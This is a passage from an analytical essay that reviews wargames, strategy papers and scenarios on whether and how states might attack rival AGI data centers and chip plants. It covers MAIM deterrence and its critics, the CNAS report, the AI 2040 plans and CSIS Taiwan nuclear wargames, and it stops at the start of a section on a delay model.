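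Secrecy also counted against cyber retaliation. Some participants thought the American public needed to see a response, and one argued that it had to be physical because nobody would know about a cyber or covert operation. This suggests that leaders won't always prefer sabotage, even though it is deniable. Deniability makes it easier for the other side to back down, but an operation the president can't mention does little to show voters that he has acted.

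All of this reasoning depends on harm already done. A Chinese AGI program that is merely ahead has killed no Americans, so an adviser who wants to bomb its data centers can't cite deaths to justify the attack and has no past harm by which to judge whether it is proportionate. The adviser would have to argue from predicted harm, which brings back the unresolved argument about whether a lead in AGI would last.

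### An opponent that can hit back

In the CSIS games involving Russia and China, which both have large nuclear arsenals, participants repeatedly talked about avoiding a third world war. The options they considered against Russia included targeting Wagner Group mercenaries in Africa, sending an aircraft carrier to the region and moving more troops to Poland. One participant objected even to moving forces because they thought it risked a miscalculation for too little benefit. In the Iran game, by contrast, participants were confident that the United States would win.

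Six of ten participants voted that the United States was at war with Russia, yet nobody in that game advocated the kind of military campaign that the Iran group wanted.

In the China game, participants discussed retaliating with cyberattacks on infrastructure inside China, and at least one accepted that people would die. Another asked whether the group really meant critical infrastructure "in the Chinese homeland". They worried that China would regard such an attack as disproportionate and move straight to open military conflict. Some replied that China had just done the same to the United States, and others questioned whether their government should be willing to target Chinese civilians. Missile strikes on data centers in mainland China would be a more visible attack on the homeland than hacking, and would presumably meet more opposition from participants.

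Participants were more willing to use force around Taiwan. One wanted to harass the Chinese ships enforcing the blockade, and another wanted to start moving forces on the assumption that fighting had begun. The word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11 times, even though the people poisoned in Chicago were Americans. If these participants are a guide, American officials might accept military risks to protect Taiwan, including its chip plants, well before they would agree to bomb a data center in mainland China.

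### The thresholds and the evidence for them

Five conditions came up as reasons to accept more risk. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Where participants raised it or acted on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's lead would be lasting | Two Moonshots, six runs | No physical attack named among the responses |
| Little time remains | Two Moonshots, six runs | Depended on what each participant meant by AGI |
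| The attacker's identity is clear | Robot Insurgency, all four runs; CSIS games on Russia and China | Applies to retaliation more than to a preventive attack |
| Many people have died | CSIS game on Iran | One game, against a weaker opponent |
| The opponent can't retaliate severely | CSIS game on Iran, compared with the other two | Iran was also the deadliest case and the one with the surest attribution |

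The first two conditions are the most relevant to a preventive attack on a rival's AI, and participants in Two Moonshots were at least thinking about such a rival. But the summary findings don't include how many participants held each view or whether anyone changed their mind during the session. The demand for clear attribution has the broadest support because it came up in two organizations' exercises, which used different scenarios.

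The CSIS games can't separate the effects of the last three conditions, because Iran's attack killed the most people, left the least doubt about who was responsible and came from the weakest opponent. Any one of these could explain why participants wanted strikes. Harding recognizes the problem and expects that in future games a strong military response will require many deaths, and that fear of rapid escalation will restrain players more against a near-peer than against a country like Iran. Both hypotheses fit the three games, but the games didn't test them independently.

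The CSIS researchers would like to run 30 to 40 more games, varying casualties, the opponent's strength, the certainty of attribution and the involvement of cyber experts. Two settings for each factor would give 16 combinations, so 40 games would allow only two or three per combination. That would be enough to detect a large effect of deaths or of the opponent's strength, because each comparison could use all the games. It would probably not be enough to show how the factors interact, for example whether thousands of deaths would lead participants to recommend striking China.

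RAND's Viral Uplift exercises had 119 participants, whose advice depended on issues including the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, according to Shenk and colleagues. The key takeaways don't give any participant's threshold, and a threshold for responding to an AI-designed virus might not apply to data centers.

Everyone whose reasons appear in these records was advising an American president. This is a serious gap, because in Intelligence Rising China was more often the side that used force against a rival neglecting safety. In *Red Kraken*, a newer CSIS exercise about a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, members of two US House committees played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent may imitate how China has behaved in past cyber operations, but it has no precedent for deciding whether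 to bomb a rival's data centers to stop AGI, because China has never faced that decision.

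## Thresholds in written strategies

Players and game designers can find reasons to attack a rival's AI project in the work of strategists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

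The late attacks on the leader in Intelligence Rising all came before the MAIM paper, so the players didn't get the idea from it. This gives some support to the paper's claim that states will attack a leader by default. Later exercises are weaker evidence because their players may have read the paper.

### Fighting now or later

The reasoning predates AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

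Political scientist Karl Mueller applies the theory of preventive and preemptive war to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state starts a preventive war because it thinks fighting now is better than fighting later, and a preemptive war because it thinks the other side is about to strike. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually isn't. By these definitions, bombing a data center because of what its AI might do next year is preventive, although defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) call it preemption and self-defense.

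A race to AGI leads to an attack only if it frightens a government enough to make it want to use force, and the government then decides that force would help. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs matter more at both points than how close AGI really is. He also warns that Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy it and try to put it to better use, in which case bombing the data centers would destroy what they planned to steal.

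A government may have so little to lose by attempting a hack that it will try even when the hack probably won't work. Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because everyone can see how great the losses would be.

### From espionage to missiles

MAIM rests on the idea that a superintelligent AI could upset the balance of power. A country that controlled such an AI might be able to track every enemy submarine or intercept every missile, making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that in either case a rival has reason to stop the project before it is finished.

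"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a small lead could become a large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI research completely. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival six months behind at the start would then be behind by about five years of progress at the old pace.

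Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the rival to respond in steps, and they give an example of an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile moves from mild to severe.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on an AI company's messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing trained models, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
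| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Kinetic attacks are on the fourth rung, but a large campaign against many data centers is on the fifth. The missile strike in the "Optimal China" game, which destroyed much of the world's compute, would probably belong on the fifth. Any physical attack big enough to stop the United States might belong there too. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI sector with kinetic attacks would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks".

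The MAIM paper says some leaders may consider bombing a data center after cyberattacks have failed, if they believe it would be worse to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. The paper attributes this argument to the leaders and adds that kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary". It reserves the top rung of its escalation ladder for "dire circumstances". It doesn't tie kinetic attacks or the top rung to a level of AI capability or a probability of disaster. More generally, it says a state can expect an attack on its project if any rival believes the project "poses an unacceptable risk".

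This threshold depends entirely on what the attacker believes. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots similarly thought that a lasting lead would change what was worth risking.

The paper also proposes ways to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would develop better cyberweapons so that they don't need to use missiles. Inspectors, or AIs that can check a site without revealing its secrets, would help identify data centers that only run consumer services. Each side would agree not to fortify its data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. Governments would keep advanced chips away from extremist groups and rogue governments, which might not respond rationally to threats.

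Another proposal is to build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this might also make an attack more tempting. Participants in the CSIS games called for strikes when thousands had died, so an attacker might hope that hitting a data center in a desert would provoke a milder response. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, in which a state puts likely targets near civilians so that striking them seems more likely to cause escalation. Nobody has tested which effect of remote siting would be larger.

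### Three claims about China and the United States

Oscar Delaney's article for IAPS breaks MAIM into three claims. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker. He then estimates the probability of each claim, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
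- China will attack American AI development to prevent this (about 60 percent).
- The United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But he counts the second claim as true only if China's attacks cause a delay that long, so the first two claims alone imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States also gives way. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China does serious damage but the United States doesn't back down.

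Delaney gives no separate probability for a missile strike, and these figures shouldn't be read as one. He lists six kinds of attack in order of severity, and thinks the more severe ones are much less likely. They are cyberattacks, hiring criminals to damage data centers, assassinating leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and two uses of nuclear weapons. He thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan.

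James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the fear behind the first claim. He argues that a country with enough well-protected nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army, and that AGI is unlikely to change this. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and nobody could rehearse it. The threatened country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and even smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's territory. Fearon's example is North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons, even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

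Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't warrant a preemptive attack, and he means this to cover superintelligence as well. He objects to assuming that AGI could have any power the laws of physics allow, because the only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

In the earlier inequality, qL > C, Fearon's argument lowers L, the harm from coming second, while C, the expected harm from attacking, stays high because the rival also has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons therefore make an attack both dangerous and less necessary. This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but it helps much less with the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. And if Mueller is right about beliefs, a government that has never accepted Fearon's argument might attack anyway.

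### Seeing what a rival has built

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being hit first. They point out that a country can see nuclear missiles coming, whereas AI development might take place in hidden data centers or be spread over many sites. Even if the work were in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the AI was. Delaney helped write both critiques, so they are not independent.

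Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered this and other objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would have the same problem without MAIM. Their proposals would at least add inspections. They also argue that the largest data centers produce too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI labs is lax.

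They are probably right about the source of the problem, but a leader deciding whether to attack would still face it. A satellite can show a large building that uses a lot of power, but not whether the AI inside has started doing its own research. The attacker would need spies or hackers to find that out. The original MAIM paper suggests, optimistically, that a flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program would be enough to spy on most companies.

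The reply doesn't address Delaney's IAPS article, which came out later and draws on the reply. He thinks China could follow American progress fairly well but might misjudge where that progress was leading. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, and predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is harder than stealing its plans. Two Moonshots participants doubted even an American company's claim to have AGI, though the US government could presumably have sent someone to check it.

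### Where the red line would be

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI, where a country can move toward superintelligence in steps so small that no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" in that case, but they don't say that bombing would be. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

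Hendrycks and Khoja quote another critic, David Abecassis, who worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. They would also use inspections to support earlier red lines with more margin.

A rival may not have time to climb the ladder even if the recursion takes months. Suppose the recursion takes six months, and the rival needs two months to notice it and one to decide what to do. If the rival then spends a month each on espionage, covert sabotage and overt sabotage, it reaches the kinetic rung just as the recursion ends. It could save time by spying in advance, and successful sabotage would slow the recursion. But a government that doubted its cyberweapons would have a reason to skip rungs, which would defeat the ladder's purpose. Delaney adds that the recursion is a fuzzy threshold,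 because AIs take over research gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. According to Mueller, a clear line makes a threat more believable but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

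Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival state would confirm its "belligerent intentions" if it ignored demands for transparency, fortified its project and continued despite milder sabotage, and that others could then consider "sober next steps". This may be the closest they come to a threshold for the upper rungs. The test has a serious flaw, because a state that has just been sabotaged would probably fortify its data centers and refuse inspectors whatever its intentions were.

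Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection, proposes common safety and security standards, with trade penalties for countries that break them. In extreme cases, such as AI that helps to spread weapons of mass destruction, a coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the target would have violated a standard that everyone knew about. This is the clearest threshold in these proposals, but governments would first have to agree on the standards.

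### Whether the threat would be believed

A threat to attack data centers works only if the other side takes it seriously. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the other side would, because the attacker would risk severe retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous for China's leaders than a cyberattack. They might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also couldn't be sure that an attack would work.

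Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM only requires the leading state to expect that someone will disrupt its project. It doesn't require a state to retaliate after an attack, or even to know who carried one out. This deals with the complaint that retaliation and attribution are unreliable in cyberspace, but not with China's fear of what the United States would do next.

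They cite the American nuclear threat to show that a vague red line can deter cyberattacks on the power grid. But the third rung of MAIM's escalation ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centers. If the American threat is as effective as they say, it should also deter China from carrying out those attacks.

The two sides also disagree about norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now treat training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. MAIM would require them to see frontier AI projects as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The IAPS article says attitudes could change but might not do so in time.

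Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Even a believable threat might not stop a rival, because giving up an AI project costs about as much as losing it to an attack. Let V be what the leading state gains if it finishes the project, D the further harm it suffers if a rival attacks successfully, and p the chance of that attack. If stopping is worth zero, the threat works only if

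p > V / (V + D).

With invented values of V = 100 and D = 10, the leader stops only if it thinks an attack is more than 91 percent likely to happen and succeed. If the attack would also start a war, raising D to 1,000, a chance of just over 9 percent is enough. Much of MAIM's deterrent effect may therefore come from the danger of a wider war, which also makes the attacker hesitate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if the rival kept racing, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky ways of developing AI. That is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, which is a more modest claim than saying it would prevent one.

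### What the CNAS report recommended

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought these arguments into the news. Its author, Jacob Stokes, works at the Washington think tank and was a national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how that would affect competition between the United States and China.

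The executive summary does not recommend bombing. The relevant recommendation, one of nine, is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Some headlines gave a very different impression. Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), in TechRadar, was the most extreme and attributed that instruction to Stokes. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), called the strikes a recommendation. A headline on the Chinese site China.com, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), called them an extremely reckless proposal, although the article's summary described CNAS only as openly discussing them.

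The headlines had a basis in the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com.

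Stokes went further at an online event about a week after publication. According to a South China Morning Post story, partly reproduced on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes. The government would also have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. The newspaper's headline, that the United States was "urged to consider" strikes, is fair. Stokes wants the government to prepare the option, but he did not urge anyone to use it.

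The same story quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". His objection applies to any preventive attack on AI, including those under MAIM.

Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for strikes. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might not always succeed. He finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. If he's right, a Chinese breakthrough would be less of an emergency than MAIM implies, and the United States might have time to catch up or steal the technology.

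The recommended exercise would have difficulty setting a red line for intervention. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AGI too vague to serve as one, and the differing definitions in Two Moonshots support their view. Stokes proposes tracking the inputs to AGI and setting performance thresholds for the most advanced systems, which could give players something more definite to react to. But he also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment. In that case, players would have to decide when to intervene without ever learning that China had crossed the line.

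## How the attacked side answers

No published account of an AGI exercise, including the "Optimal China" game, describes in any detail how a country retaliated for a strike on its data centers or chip plants. In Intelligence Rising, many attacks came too late for the attacked side to respond.

The best remaining evidence comes from written scenarios, arguments among strategists, and Taiwan wargames that don't involve AGI. Two of the scenarios are in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, and previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026). In the main scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In "Plan B", a shorter alternative, the United States tries to slow China by force.

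### Destroying the attacker's compute in return

The most symmetrical answer to an attack on data centers is to destroy the attacker's data centers. Nobody has reported doing this in a game, but in "Plan A" the threat of it keeps a treaty in place.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains its first steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones, mostly through sales records and by looking for very large data centers. They then move the chips to sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the tracing would find about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

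The sites would also be easy for the other side to destroy. American data centers would stand in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. If China broke the deal, the United States could destroy the Chinese chips in Canada, and China could then destroy the American chips in Mongolia. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Under MAIM, data centers stay at home, so a missile strike on them hits the rival's territory. Under "Plan A", the two countries could destroy each other's chips without bombing each other's homeland. The victim would also have an obvious proportionate response, which participants in the CSIS cyber games had trouble finding.

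Hidden chips could upset this balance. In one branch of the scenario, China secretly keeps the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 processors, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. By the scenario's estimate, a project that small would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. But if both sides destroyed all their declared chips, the hidden ones might be among the largest stocks left. An AI Futures Project author makes a similar point about a global AI shutdown, in which 100,000 hidden chips might matter a great deal because so few others would be running.

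*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping gives in. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

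One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thinks even this loose arrangement is better than none.

The critic then pointed out that a country might use the threat for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. China might do so because its economy depended less on AI chips. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and that losing the declared chips would cut American output by half and Chinese output by a fifth. The United States would fall to 50 and China to 64, so China would end up with the larger economy by starting an exchange that hurt both. An unstable president might also start one for no good reason.

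Like Wildeford and Delaney, the critic doubts that anyone could tell clearly when an AI project had become dangerous. In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps has the related worry that much of the danger comes from a long period before AGI when nobody is sure how far the technology has advanced, which makes miscalculation more likely.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that exposed data centers would invite preemption, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Missiles on submarines would survive a first strike, but he sees data centers as economic hostages that their owners would feel pressure to use before losing them.

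He is probably right about false alarms, but the case for preemption is weaker. A country strikes first in a nuclear crisis to destroy weapons that might otherwise hit it. Destroying Chinese chips in Canada wouldn't protect the American chips in Mongolia, because the Chinese missiles aimed at them would still be there. Seizure is a more serious problem, because if the United States captured the Chinese data centers intact, it would gain chips, much as China did when it captured Taiwan's fabs in Intelligence Rising. Each side would then have a reason to act quickly, before the other did.

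Friedman also notes that the authors themselves give the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, both countries' most valuable computers would be within easy reach of a rival they no longer had a deal with.

A reader of the project's announcement expected countries to avoid open breaches and interfere quietly, in ways they could deny. The threat to destroy all of a rival's declared compute might not deter such small violations, because doing so would be an absurd response to a few corrupted training runs.

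### Hitting something else

The attacked side may not want to respond by striking the attacker's data centers. Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and China has 20, and Chinese missiles destroy 60 of the American units. If the United States destroyed all 20 Chinese units in return, it would still have lost three times as much compute as it destroyed. It might prefer to sink the ships or bomb the bases that launched the missiles, which would also make a second attack harder.

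No public account of an AGI game describes how the attacked side responds to a physical attack on a data center or chip plant. Participants in the CSIS cyber games discussed military retaliation, but for attacks on power, water and a dam.

*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more facilities belonging to American companies. A war that starts for other reasons can therefore spread to data centers, and a government that bombs a rival's military bases might lose compute in return.

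If the United States bombed Chinese data centers, China could also blockade Taiwan, or capture or destroy the fabs there. This would cut off most of the new chips that American companies depend on. The United States has no equally good target, because China's own fabs produce far fewer advanced chips.

Players in Intelligence Rising blockaded and invaded Taiwan, but the published examples don't present either move as revenge for a strike on compute. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a written scenario, both countries rush to build the world's largest chip plant after TSMC is destroyed. Even optimistic projections put the new plants more than four years away, and growth in compute has a hard ceiling for about half a decade. That would hurt China too, so it might prefer to capture the fabs or threaten them rather than destroy them.

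### Dispersal and hardening

A country that expects more strikes can spread its remaining chips over many sites, put them underground or surround them with air defenses. Strategists have argued for protecting data centers, but no published AGI game shows a victim doing it after an attack.

Data centers would be hard to secure in a hurry. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in the original design than to add later, and that some can't be added later at all. Many new data centers will also be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets and new clusters of data centers to change military planning, particularly in Asia and the Pacific.

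Dispersal would also require secrecy. If spies learned where the chips had gone, the owner would have the inconvenience of many small sites but little protection. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated in the Trump White House and found all the new American data centers vulnerable to Chinese spying. A government could also transfer the surviving chips to one leading project, which would reduce the delay but might give the attacker a more obvious next target.

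Under mutually assured compute destruction, protecting data centers would look like preparing to break the deal. One reader worried that a country with a secretly built AI could move a few percent of its chips out of bombing range, then use them to run that AI and direct its robots and drones. A rival that saw trucks leaving a data center in Mongolia would have to decide whether the owner was moving chips out of fear or to cheat, and might attack before the trucks arrived.

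### "Plan B" and a rival that keeps going

In "Plan B", which SmarterX summarizes as a US-led coalition's fight against China, the American president declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. The president takes control of all advanced AI development in the United States and combines it into a single program called "The Project".

The coalition begins with cyberattacks that shut down Chinese data centers and damage equipment in chip plants. As the campaign intensifies, it moves toward physical attacks on infrastructure. By then, the dangers include a blockade of Taiwan and attacks on data centers in the United States.

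China keeps building AI, and by 2031 analysts expect China to reach superintelligence before the end of the year. The president can either go to war or accept a "handoff", in which the government loosens its restrictions and lets broadly superhuman American AIs take over. The paper recommends that the president reject both options and look for a better plan.

They estimate that the campaign would delay China by tens of percent at best. If China needed two more years, for example, a 30 percent delay would give the United States about seven extra months. The campaign would also destroy much of the trust needed for an agreement like "Plan A". They consider even a well-executed "Plan B" worse than "Plan A" or "Plan S", a global shutdown of advanced AI development. If executed badly, "Plan B" turns back into an uncontrolled race.

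China may therefore respond more effectively by continuing its AI development than by firing missiles, because the United States then has to keep escalating to get the same result. This fits the objection by Rehman and colleagues that a threatened state may keep racing anyway.

"Plan B" is a short written scenario. One author explained that the shorter scenarios are less detailed than "Plan A" and deliberately end ambiguously, so "Plan B" doesn't describe the war the president might choose or how China would fight it. The authors clearly take the danger of war seriously. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, lists World War III among five huge problems created by racing to superintelligence, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

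### Strikes on the Chinese mainland in Taiwan wargames

General war broke out in several AGI games, but the published accounts don't trace any of these wars to a strike on compute. The best record of how a nuclear power might respond to attacks on its homeland is a CSIS wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028.

Mark Cancian and colleagues ran the game 15 times with 85 participants for *Confronting Armageddon* (2024). They varied China's nuclear posture and whether American forces had authority to strike the Chinese mainland. The players acted as military commanders who could recommend using nuclear weapons or negotiating.

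Conventional strikes on mainland China did not provoke a nuclear response. The researchers count eight cases of nuclear use. In seven, a China team used nuclear weapons first because its invasion was failing and it feared defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. In the eighth, an American team wrongly believed it was losing. The researchers concluded that American war plans should accept more risk in striking the mainland.

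The lack of a nuclear response in these games is only limited evidence that mainland strikes would not provoke one. If, hypothetically, ten games included such strikes and each had a 10 percent chance of a nuclear response, there would still be about a 35 percent chance of seeing none. In one of two earlier exercises described by CNAS (2023), the China team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after attacks on its mainland.

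The CSIS team also recorded how the American side answered when a China team facing defeat used nuclear weapons:

| American answer | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked cities, or military and economic targets inside them | 3 | All-out nuclear war |
| Used nuclear weapons against the invasion force | 1 | Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed; return to the prewar situation |

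The choice of target mattered a great deal in these seven games. All three attacks on cities or on infrastructure inside them led to all-out nuclear war, while the one limited attack on the invasion force did not. A country that used nuclear weapons against data centers in or near cities could easily end up in the third row, even if it only wanted to destroy chips. A conventional missile would kill far fewer people, and the games don't show where the line between the two cases falls.

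The attacked side also couldn't count on disarming its opponent. The American attack on China's nuclear forces left China enough weapons to retaliate and force a settlement. IAPS expects that even a superintelligent AI would probably leave dozens of warheads usable, and that the other side would probably launch them. A larger American arsenal didn't deter the China teams either. The researchers later used this finding in the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* to argue against building more warheads.

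Sudden losses also distorted judgment. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and two American teams concluded that they were heading for defeat. The people running the game thought these losses were normal and expected the Americans to recover. One of the two teams accepted a bad settlement, and the other used nuclear weapons. A government that lost half its compute overnight might make the same mistake, particularly if it did not know how quickly it could replace the chips.

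A war over Taiwan is an imperfect comparison. The mainland strikes came after the war had begun, when China presumably expected attacks on its bases, whereas a strike on data centers to stop AGI might be the first shot. The CSIS researchers also deliberately minimized political factors, and they warn against using the results to estimate how likely nuclear use is. A president deciding how to respond to an attack on data centers would face voters, allies and rivals that a military commander in the game could mostly ignore. Finally, the game tested American strikes on China, while Delaney's analysis of MAIM assumes that China attacks the United States.

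In the CSIS game, China could absorb attacks on its mainland because they didn't decide the war, and it turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose something vital. The most important difference in an AGI crisis is that leaders might see the loss of their data centers as that kind of defeat, if they believed the race to AGI would decide their country's future. The game's main finding would then be evidence against the idea that strikes on data centers are safe. If leaders instead shared Fearon's view that nuclear weapons will still protect them, they could accept losing the race much more easily.

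Wargames also differ on how far a nuclear war would go. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from a Taiwan exercise that nuclear escalation could stay below a large strategic exchange, though such a conflict might be long and indecisive. Three of the 15 CSIS games ended in a large strategic exchange.

### Negotiating after an attack

Negotiation ended most of the CSIS games. Ten ended in a ceasefire, with China withdrawing from Taiwan in five and keeping an enclave on the island in the other five. Matthew Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, conclude that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from gambling on nuclear weapons. They recommend offering China a way to back down without humiliation.

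No published account of an AGI game describes talks after a strike on compute, and the deals that teams improvised late in Intelligence Rising often collapsed. "Plan A" relies on negotiation before anyone attacks. One of its authors expects the side that is falling behind to want a deal more. If so, a strike that erased the leader's advantage might make the leader more interested in a deal and the attacker less interested.

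Friedman favors smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections, reversible concessions and outside help in settling disputes, instead of a grand bargain. Some of these steps might survive an attack better than "Plan A" would, because neither country would have to move its computers abroad first. The CNAS report recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. When the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

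A ceasefire over data centers would be harder to design than one over Taiwan, where satellite images could verify that an army had withdrawn. A country that promised to stop its AGI project would have to let inspectors see the chips and software it had just tried to protect from missiles, and the attacker would have to promise not to use the inspectors' findings to choose its next targets.

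## How much delay the destruction of compute would buy

Published accounts of the games give no figures for how long an attack on data centers or fabs would delay the target country, and "Plan B" offers only a rough guess. The most detailed public estimate comes from a quantitative model published in 2026, in which large attacks on compute delay a country by roughly one to five years, but the country still reaches superintelligence if determined to continue.

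Oscar Delaney, a critic of the MAIM proposal, was a mentor on the modeler's project, and Adam Khoja, a defender of the proposal, gave feedback.

### How the model works

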